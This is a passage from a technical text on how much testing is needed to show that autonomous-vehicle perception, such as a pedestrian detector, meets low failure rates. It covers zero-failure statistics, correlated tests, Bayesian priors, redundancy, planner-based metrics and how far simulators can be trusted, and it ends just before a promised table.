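If a detector misses a pedestrian with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, it gets through n encounters without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want this probability to be small for a detector that is just bad enough to reject. If they accept a risk a of passing such a detector, they set (1 − p)ⁿ = a and solve for n:

n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

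Here p is the claimed failure rate and 1 − a is the confidence. At 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and n is close to 3/p for small p.

| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% per encounter | 59 encounters |
| 1% per encounter | 299 encounters |
| 1 in 1,000 encounters | 2,995 encounters |
| 1 in 10,000 encounters | 29,956 encounters |
| 1 in a million encounters | About 3 million encounters |
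| 10⁻⁸ per hour | About 3 × 10⁸ hours, or some 34,000 years |

The last row is the top-level target from the lane-centring example. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years to demonstrate it. Pai's limit for airport signs, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, is more practical to demonstrate, requiring 14,978 signs without a miss, or about 7,500 flights with two signs each.

A confidence of 95% means that a detector with a failure rate of p or worse had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that a detector that passed has a failure rate below p, because that probability also depends on how likely the detector was to meet that limit before the test.

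### Tests with a few failures

A test that allows no failures rejects many good detectors. If the limit is one miss in 1,000 encounters, a detector that misses one in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a miss. To pass 95% of the time, a detector's miss rate would have to be about 1/58 of the limit.

Testers can allow k failures if they run more tests. They choose n so that a detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of k or fewer failures:

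Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Encounters for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a detector with half that miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/p | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 4.74/p | About 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | 6.30/p | About 6,300 | 39% |
| 10 | 16.96/p | About 17,000 | 77% |

The team has to choose the row before the test. Suppose it plans for no failures but allows itself to extend the test to 4,740 encounters if it sees one. The chance of passing a detector whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then rises from 5% to 7.6%. Allowing a second extension raises it to 9.4%.

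By the same calculation, one failure in the Subaru's 53 night-time braking trials lets testers rule out only failure rates above 8.6%, even if they treat all the trials as independent samples of the same situation.

### Related frames

A car that drives past 100 stop signs and records 40 frames of each has 4,000 frames, but they contain much less information than 4,000 independent ones. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

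design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of frames per encounter, and r is the correlation between misses in two frames of the same encounter. Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the number of independent frames they are worth. If the detector missed no signs at all, the results would be:

| Correlation r | Design effect | Equivalent independent frames | Miss rates per frame that the test rules out |
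|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,000 | Above 0.075% |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 816 | Above 0.37% |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 195 | Above 1.5% |
| 1 | 40 | 100 | Above 3.0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, supporting a claim of one miss in 1,000 frames would take about 61,400 frames from 1,535 signs. Recording more frames of the same signs would hardly help. With 80 frames per sign instead of 40, the 100 signs would be equivalent to 198 independent frames instead of 195.

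Estimating r is difficult because testers infer it from how misses cluster, so a test without misses provides no estimate. They can use a value from an earlier version of the detector, which may not fit the new one, or assume that r is 1, which means counting encounters instead of frames. Encounters can also be correlated. If the car passes the same 100 signs 30 times each, the 3,000 encounters provide only as much evidence as 194 independent ones at a correlation of 0.5.

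Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model correlation between tests by letting the probability of a failure depend on whether the previous test failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider an assessor who is not certain that successive results are independent. As failure-free results accumulate, the confidence the assessor can justify in the worst case first rises, then falls back towards zero. A long run without failures can mean that the component is reliable, but it can also mean that conditions stayed easy throughout. If the assessor cannot rule out the second explanation, more results from the same easy conditions do not help.

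### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

In 1993, two papers argued that no feasible amount of testing can establish the failure rates required in aviation. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. A single failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear with one test computer, and 114 years with 10,000.

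Even if developers fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement, reaching the required failure rate can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

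In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why fixing faults improves reliability more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data from a command and control system, the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

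They also calculate what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect of a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing:

probability of surviving a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only a 0.1% chance of running a million. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, an observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure.

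A good record with earlier products gives only modest confidence in the next one. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. Littlewood and Strigini consider this probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new system is as similar to the old ones as they were to each other.

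Neither paper argues against testing for modest failure rates. Butler and Finelli consider testing infeasible for rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and several of the requirements for perception components are far less strict. Their argument applies when a developer wants to infer the whole vehicle's reliability from tests alone, or when a component has no backup and must itself meet the vehicle's target.

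### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this would take 275 million miles of driving without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

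This is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would require 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough for the equivalent claim about injuries.

By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). That is almost the distance Kalra and Paddock asked for, but distance alone does not establish their claim. All of those miles would also have to be free of fatalities and driven with equivalent software on roads comparable to those behind the national average.

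The mileage is enough to measure the rates of more frequent events. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82% reduction according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, so chance could account for an error of about 25%, far smaller than the gap between the two rates.

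The estimate of the human crash rate may be the larger source of error. Kalra and Paddock put the rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or 382 when estimated unreported crashes are included. These comparisons also cover the whole vehicle, not just its perception component.

### Starting with prior confidence

The zero-failure formula ignores everything known about a car before the test. A researcher who helped develop an alternative argued in a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that this is unrealistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that testers update with their results. But a complete distribution contains many details that nobody can justify, and when a test produces few or no failures, those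 details can determine the conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor only has to state two beliefs:

- With probability θ, the car's failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε.
- The failure rate is no lower than some tiny value, such as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre can always burst.

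Many distributions fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the test. If there were no failures, the worst case is that a good car only just meets the goal ε, while a bad car is only just worse than the claimed rate p, which gives it the best chance of passing unnoticed. Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

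For a confidence of 95%, the number of miles is approximately

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human fatality rate and ε to one hundredth of it. They calculate the miles for prior confidences of 10% and 90%. The other two rows follow from the formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Fatality-free miles needed to show that it is at least as safe |
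|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

At 90%, the method needs a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but at 50% it needs almost all of them. The last row shows that the reduction comes from the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who is already 95% sure the car meets a much stricter goal needs no test to be 95% sure it meets the weaker one.

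To justify the 90% figure, Zhao and colleagues suggest relying mainly on a simple safety subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. It uses no machine learning, and engineers can verify it by conventional means. That may work for some vehicles, but it is of little use for a learned pedestrian detector if nothing else in the car can recognise pedestrians. A record of past successes is no easier to obtain. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, reaching 90% would require eight earlier products that all met the goal. Showing that a single product met it would require 27.5 billion miles without a death, by the zero-failure formula.

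With this method, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal ε, because the assessor has expressed no belief about rates below ε.

A failure during testing increases the amount of testing a claim needs. To claim a fatality rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile after one death, the few-failure formula requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with a prior confidence of 90%. Salako and Muhammad extend the method to components that can fail either by a miss or by a false alarm. They find that an assessor who knows only the total number of failures can be too optimistic. In one of their examples, a component fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. To restore the earlier confidence, an assessor needs about 10¹⁰ further correct decisions if they ignore the type of failure and about 10¹³ if they take it into account.

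If the assessor has no evidence that good components make both kinds of error, a single failure can permanently destroy confidence in the failure-rate claim. A sceptic could believe that a good enough component would almost never raise a false alarm, and so conclude from a single one that this component is not good enough. Testers should therefore record whether each failure was a miss or a false alarm, because this takes little effort at the time and may be impossible to reconstruct later.

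### Evidence from earlier versions

Developers retrain detectors far more often than they could drive 275 million miles, so they would like to count tests of earlier versions. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much they can count. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers if the prior confidence was 90%. The new version then needs the following additional miles for the same claim:

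| Confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one | Further fatality-free miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

In the last result, the new version needs more miles than the old one did with no earlier evidence. This is because the assessor had strong grounds for confidence in the old version but has stated only that the new one is probably no worse. If the original 90% also applies directly to the new version, for example because both have the same verified safety subsystem, the assessor should state that too.

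Confidence of 99% is hard to justify for a retrained network, because training can change its response to any image. A team that adds training pictures of wheelchair users may find that the detector now misses more cyclists. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) looked at trends across versions, using 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars. Such trends help with planning, but in their 2020 paper they argue against basing safety decisions on them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each software version needs some road testing of its own, because reliability does not always improve from one version to the next.

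A perception component is easier to retest than a whole car, because testers can run the new version on the recorded encounters they used for the old one and compare the results pedestrian by pedestrian. This takes only computing time, and it works as long as the sensors stay the same and the developers have not used the recordings to improve the detector.

### Testing rare events faster

Most encounters are easy, so testers can save time by concentrating on the difficult ones. Importance sampling applies the reweighting from the previous section to individual situations, with a weight for each failure:

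weight = probability of the situation on the road / probability of the situation in the test

Cross-entropy methods choose the situations in rounds, each time moving towards those that caused failures in the previous round.

Testing only in the conditions where the detector fails can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a pedestrian in fog at night, and the detector fails only in such encounters. An overall limit of one miss in a million encounters then corresponds to one miss in 1,000 encounters in fog at night, so testers need 2,995 of these instead of 3 million ordinary encounters.

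But the testers also have to know that the detector practically never fails in the other 99.9% of encounters, and showing this by testing would still take about 3 million ordinary encounters. Importance sampling therefore works best for estimating the risk from dangers that testers already know. It cannot rule out failures in conditions nobody listed, unless the testers still sample widely enough to come across them. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically depend on detailed failure data or validated simulation models, and an error in the model affects the weights as well as the results.

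Tests can also be run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with a single input per month, whose tests take a tenth of a second each, could demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten hours in about 16 days. With ten inputs per second, as in flight control, it would take 1.14 million years. A pedestrian detector processes many frames per second, but most of them show no pedestrian, and a computer can work through recorded encounters quickly. Recording the encounters and establishing what was really there is slower. Butler and Finelli note that with ordinary software, too, checking whether an answer is correct often takes much longer than computing it.

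### Redundant channels

Engineers can also divide a strict target between two detectors, or channels, so that a pedestrian goes unnoticed only if both fail. If each channel misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and their misses are independent, the pair misses one in 100 million:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Testing each channel takes 29,956 encounters without a miss, whereas testing the pair directly would take about 300 million. The whole saving depends on independence. If 1% of each channel's misses are shared, the pair misses

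0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁶

or one pedestrian in a million, which is 100 times worse.

Two channels can share 1% of their misses without sharing a design mistake. Suppose one encounter in 100 is difficult, perhaps because of glare. Each channel misses 1% of pedestrians in difficult encounters and none in easy ones, so it misses one in 10,000 overall. Even if the channels fail independently within the difficult encounters, both miss the same pedestrian with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, which is 1% of each channel's misses. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect for programs written by separate teams. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

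Experiments have confirmed that failures coincide. Butler and Finelli describe one in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Testers could try to measure the shared fraction instead, but to show with 95% confidence that it is at most 1%, they would have to collect 299 misses by one channel and find that the other channel detected the pedestrian every time. At one miss in 10,000 encounters, this would take about 3 million encounters, enough to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁶ for the pair directly. A shorter test can be misleading. In an example from Butler and Finelli, the versions of a program each fail 10⁻⁴ times per hour and fail together 10⁻⁵ times per hour. A year of testing would most likely show no coincident failure, and engineers who then assumed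 independence would calculate a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸, over 300 times too low.

Redundancy is still worthwhile because even the pair with shared misses is 100 times better than either channel alone. Engineers can reduce the overlap by choosing sensors with different weaknesses, such as a camera and a radar, and by training the channels on different data. But false alarms increase if the car brakes whenever either channel reports a pedestrian. Two channels that each report a nonexistent pedestrian in 1% of frames will together do so in up to 2%.

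### Obstacle detection for trains

Railway researchers also rely on redundancy. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, expect a single learned component to reach only the lower levels of safety integrity, which are not enough for most safety-critical uses. They recommend pairing it with a conventional component, a dissimilar learned one or a monitor. The German research project safe.trAIn considers a failure probability of 1% per demand appropriate, and detecting 299 independent obstacles without a miss would be enough to demonstrate it.

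In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), Peleska, Haxthausen and colleagues propose a way to reduce the number of images needed to test obstacle detection on driverless freight trains. Their system has one channel with a neural network and one with conventional image processing. They sort images of obstacles into equivalence classes, whose members should all receive the same answer. For the conventional channel, a class contains all images that take the same path through the program's code. For the network, the classes are connected regions in the space of possible obstacle images. Statistical tests over these classes put an upper bound on the probability of remaining systematic errors.

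If every image in a class receives the same answer, one test image is enough for the whole class, and testers need only enough random images to reach every class. The probability that n random images all miss a class making up a share q of all images is (1 − q)ⁿ, the same expression as for a failure-free test. With 2,995 images, testers have a 95% chance of reaching any particular class that makes up one image in 1,000. For a 95% chance of reaching all of 1,000 equally common classes, they need about 9,900 images, a calculation known as the coupon collector's problem.

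The method is more convincing for the conventional channel, because engineers can read its program and list the paths, and the path an input takes determines the answer. For the network, testers cannot easily tell how many classes there are or where one ends, as the example of reflective strips showed.

To support its claim that the channels are independent, the paper cites separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, with no communication between the channels. These measures make it unlikely that one hardware failure will disable both channels. Fog can still affect both cameras at once, and that risk needs a separate argument.

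### What the calculations assume

Every calculation above assumes that the tests resemble future use. A single overall failure rate doesn't show how much it depends on conditions. The detector in the earlier example misses 0.4% of pedestrians in clear weather and 4% in fog. If the share of fog doubles from 5% to 10%, its overall rate rises from 0.58% to 0.76%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

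Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore estimate a separate failure rate for each situation, such as rain at night, and weight the rates by how often the situations occur. When they applied this to an object detector trained on road images, they found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single rate had hidden. The disadvantage is that the method needs a lot of data. Rain, wind and time of day, with two values each, give eight situations, and showing a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 in each takes 8 × 2,995 = 23,960 encounters. The method also still assumes a roughly constant failure rate within each situation.

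The component must also stay the same. Salako and Muhammad say their results hold only between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. Retraining counts as an update, and so does a new decision threshold, because it changes the rates of misses and false alarms.

Finally, the calculation holds only if testers notice every failure. If they recognise only a share s of the misses, they need about 3/(sp) encounters instead of 3/p. In the labelling example from the previous section, only 10 of the detector's 25 misses were visible in the results. At that share, a claim of one miss in 1,000 would take about 7,500 encounters instead of 2,995. False alarms can also be hard to recognise. If a car brakes and nothing happens, testers may have to simulate what would have happened without braking to tell whether the detection was wrong.

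Mistakes in such assumptions can matter more than the number of tests. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong". When the claimed failure rate is very low, even a small chance of a false assumption can greatly increase the expected rate. Suppose a safety case claims a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, but there is a 1% chance that one of its assumptions is false and the true rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour. The expected rate is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 11 times the claim. Further failure-free tests under the same false assumption would not reveal the error.

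## From detection scores to vehicle behaviour

The failure rates in the previous section count missed pedestrians and signs, but people are hurt when the car fails to stop. Safety cases often don't explain how one leads to the other. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier safety case template whose main claim is that there are at most 89 crashes per million miles. One of its lower-level claims is that the detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't explain how this detection rate affects the crash rate.

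Detection scores usually give every object equal weight. Suppose a test contains 1,000 pedestrians, 950 on the pavement and 50 in the car's lane. One detector misses 20 people on the pavement, and another misses 20 in the lane. Both have a recall of 98%, but the second misses 40% of the people in the lane, whom the car is most likely to hit.

### Two detectors with the same recall

Which frames a detector misses matters too. Suppose a car drives at 54 km/h towards a dummy in its lane, and its camera records ten frames a second from 60 metres away. The car travels 1.5 metres per frame, so it records 40 frames on the approach. Detector A misses the first ten, in which the dummy looks small. Detector B misses every fourth frame. Both miss 10 of the 40 frames, for a recall of 75%, and neither raises a false alarm.

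Braking at 7.5 m/s², the car needs 15 metres to stop. Its planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, waits for several detections before it brakes, so that a single false alarm has no effect. The outcome depends on the exact rule:

| The planner brakes after | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Four detections in a row | Brakes at 40.5 metres and stops 25.5 metres from the dummy | Never brakes |
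| Four detections in the last five frames | Brakes at 40.5 metres and stops 25.5 metres from the dummy | Brakes at 54 metres and stops 39 metres from the dummy |

With detector B, the car hits the dummy at full speed under the first rule, but under the second it stops 13.5 metres earlier than with detector A. Long runs of misses are usually more dangerous than scattered ones, but scattered misses can be more dangerous if the planner requires consecutive detections. Testers therefore cannot tell from recall which detector is safer unless they also know how the planner uses the detections.

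### Weighting errors by their consequences

Salay and colleagues fill the gap with what they call hazardous misperception patterns. Each combines a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. A pattern of errors might be that the detector misses a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames. In simplified form, their calculation adds a third factor to the earlier formula for missed stop signs, the probability that the errors cause a crash:

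crash rate = rate of the scenario × probability of the errors in the scenario × probability that they cause a crash

To use it, engineers have to show that they have found every dangerous sequence of errors. They can do this by hand for the braking rules in the table, but it is much harder for a planner that is itself a neural network.

A simpler approach is to give nearby objects more weight. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether this and other measures predict how well a car drives. They trained eight types of lidar detector, saved each halfway through training and at the end, and connected all 16 versions to the same planner. Each version then drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties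 for collisions and traffic violations. The table shows the strength of the correlations, with 1 for a perfect linear relationship:

| Measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average precision weighted towards near objects | Below 0.805 | 0.955 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
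| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

A detection counts as correct in the nuScenes score if its centre is close enough to the object's. The score also includes errors in position, size, direction and speed. Weighting by distance improved predictions of collisions but not of the driving score, probably because the weighting favours cautious cars that complete less of the route.

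The last two measures are planner-based. Testers run the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then measure how far apart the two planned paths are. Both measures predicted collisions less well than average precision, even though they should discount harmless errors automatically. This is possibly because they average over all frames of a route, so one dangerous second hardly changes the result.

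With only 16 detectors, the smaller differences in the table mean little. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.852 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95. Including half-trained detectors probably also made the correlations stronger, since large differences in quality are easy to detect. A correlation helps rank detectors, but even the best of the 16 may cause too many collisions. Ranking is still useful during development, because computing the measures takes about four minutes, while driving the routes takes three days per detector.

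Schreier and colleagues did not test every planner-based measure. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced one that agreed with people's judgements significantly more often than existing detection measures. That is encouraging, but agreement with people's opinions of detection errors does not show that the measure predicts driving outcomes. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) adds that testers should compare planner-based scores only if they come from the same planner, and should verify that planner first. The choice of planner matters, since switching between the two braking rules reversed the order of the detectors.

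### Recorded images and closed-loop tests

Testers can compute all these measures on recordings, but a recording continues in the same way whatever the detector reports. With detector B and the second braking rule, the car would have stopped 39 metres from the dummy, so most of the 40 frames would never have occurred. If an error made a car drift sideways, the recording would lack views of the road from the car's new positions. Only a closed-loop test can show either effect.

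*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared tests on recorded images with closed-loop tests for three neural networks that steer a car directly from camera images. The comparison used 90 scenarios in the commercial simulator PreScan. A network failed the recorded-image test if its steering angle was wrong by an average of 2.5° or more, and it failed the closed-loop test if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

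| Network | Passed both tests | Failed both | Failed only in closed loop | Failed only on recorded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 |

The tests disagreed in 46% to 63% of the scenarios, almost always because the test on recorded images missed a failure. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° in every frame, but the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre because the small errors added up. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as certain road types, in which testers could rely on recorded images alone, but found none in which the two tests agreed with a probability above 71%.

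The size of the disagreement depends partly on the limits. The 2.5° limit was calculated for a car at 30 km/h, which would be a metre off centre after 2.7 seconds if it headed away from the centre at that angle. At 60 km/h, the same calculation gives 1.3°. A stricter limit on the steering error would have caught some of the missed failures, though not the one with errors below 1°.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the comparison but changed two parts of the method. They looked only at the three seconds before each failure, because averaging over a whole drive can obscure a few bad frames among many good ones. They also took the correct steering angle from the most similar image in the training data, because the original angles came from an autopilot that had taken a different path from the network and so had seen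 different images.

With these changes, the two kinds of test agreed in 94% of cases for one network and 100% for the other in simulation, and in 83% and 86% on a small radio-controlled car. With the original method, the recorded-image test missed 11 of 18 failures for one network and 9 of 18 for the other in the study's own simulated drives.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems. Stocco and colleagues could choose the right three seconds only because a closed-loop test had already shown where the car left the road. A tester with only recordings does not know where to look. Stocco and colleagues also caused the failures by corrupting the images, for instance with artificial fog, and such corruption may produce larger errors than a slow drift does. Still, the study supports reporting the worst few seconds of each recording as well as the average.

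Ul Haq and colleagues found only weak correlations between steering error and distance from the lane centre, whereas Schreier and colleagues found strong ones between detection scores and collisions. However, Schreier and colleagues compared detectors, averaged over all routes, while Ul Haq and colleagues compared scenarios for a single network. A score on recorded data may therefore show which of two detectors leads to better driving on average without showing where either will fail. A pedestrian detector also affects the car less directly than a steering network does, so neither study's results automatically apply to it.

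### When a simulated result is credible

Most closed-loop tests take place in simulators because nobody wants to drive a real car at a real child. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, checked whether two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, give the same results. They tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers of pedestrians, on a straight road with one person crossing. In each simulator, a search program generated 400 scenarios with a collision or a near miss. Borg and colleagues called a scenario unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian, then ran it in the other simulator:

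| Unsafe scenarios found in | Number | Still unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Of the 151 PreScan scenarios that became safe, PeVi detected the pedestrian in 45. In the other 106, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close, although both simulators started from the same speeds and positions. In another 38 scenarios, PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but not in Pro-SiVIC.

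Borg and colleagues removed buildings and shadows to make the two scenes as similar as possible, but the pedestrians still differed in clothing and arm movements, and one scene had mountains on the horizon. The study included no real drives, so it could not establish which simulator was closer to reality. The only finding about when PeVi fails that held in both simulators was that it is unreliable above 72 km/h. A team using only one simulator would have drawn several further conclusions that the second did not support.

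One response is to keep only the failures that occur in several simulators. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested lane-keeping systems this way. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in two others. When they searched with a single simulator, 47% of the failures they found also occurred in the others. Searching with two simulators at once raised this to 70%. Keeping only shared failures saves engineers from investigating simulator bugs, but it can discard real failures that only one simulator reproduces. Simulators can also share mistakes, as redundant detectors can.

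Simulators also differ in how much of the perception they include. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared detailed simulators with simple ones on two driving systems. For one of the systems, Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator produced lidar data that the car had to interpret, while the simple one gave it the position of every obstacle. The two kinds of simulator gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other, but mainly because both reported a pass. (The paper assigns the higher rate to Autoware Mini, but its precision and recall figures imply the reverse.) Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. When one reported a failure, the other also did at most about a quarter of the time.

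They then trained a program to predict when the simulators would agree, and used the simple one only in those cases. On average, this found 2.1 times as many failures as running the detailed simulator alone for the same time. But when they took a sample of emergency-braking scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed. The method is therefore good for finding failures but not for showing that there are none.

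Even a single simulator can give different results for the same scenario. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially inconsistent in this way. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), possible causes include delays in communication between programs and variations in a neural network's response time. A single pass is therefore weak evidence, so testers should run each scenario several times. Repetition reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct errors that are the same in every run, such as simulated fog that is too thin.

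For perception, the main question is whether a network responds to rendered images as it does to real ones. Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated drives with real recordings that had similar steering angles. For two of their networks, the average steering error on the simulated and real images differed by no more than 2.5° in about 96% of the pairs. For the third, only 66% of the pairs were this close, and the larger error was always on the simulated images. Simulated images can therefore be adequate for one network but not for another.

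Stocco and colleagues pointed out that the matched images often looked quite different, so they used a neural network to make the simulated ones look more realistic. For one steering network trained on real images, this reduced the average difference in error by two thirds. For the other, the average fell only slightly, and fewer pairs stayed within the limit than before. Making simulated images look more realistic therefore does not guarantee that a network's errors on them will be similar to its errors on real images.

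In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) review 235 studies on the gap between simulation and reality. They argue that testers should check whether a difference between the two changes a test's verdict. A visible flaw in an image may not affect the car, while a small delay can determine whether it brakes in time. Only three of the studies measured all four things such a check could involve: sensor data, the driving system's behaviour, the vehicle's motion and the safety outcome.

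Lambertenghi and colleagues want testers to run the same scenarios in simulation and reality, and to report separately how often the car passes in simulation but fails in reality, which gives false confidence, and how often it fails in simulation but passes in reality, which wastes engineers' time. The first mismatch is more dangerous and takes more work to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of simulated passes would be failures in reality, testers would need 299 independent scenarios that the car passes in simulation, and the real car would have to pass them all.

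The evidence also has to match the claim. Euro NCAP's protocol for virtual testing permits idealised perception, so a pass does not show that the detector is robust. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) similarly said that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception. They said lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce.

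In November 2026, ISO announced the first international standard for judging such simulators, ISO/PAS 34506. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it qualifies a virtual test environment at three levels: how well the environment performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. For a pedestrian detector, evidence at the first level could include miss rates on matching real and simulated scenes. The third level matters because a simulator that suits one test may not suit another. Manufacturers can use the standard to support their evidence for type approval under the new UN Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements.

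### Driving models without a separate detector

Some driving systems have no detector whose output testers could score. An end-to-end model is a neural network, or several trained together, that turns sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Ul Haq and colleagues tested simple examples. Some newer models also output boxes around objects, but a correct box does not prove that the model used it to plan the path.

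Safety engineers can still require such a car to stop at stop signs, and they can test whether it does. What they lose is the information about why it stopped and how close it came to failing. For the three stop-sign requirements from earlier sections, the change looks like this:

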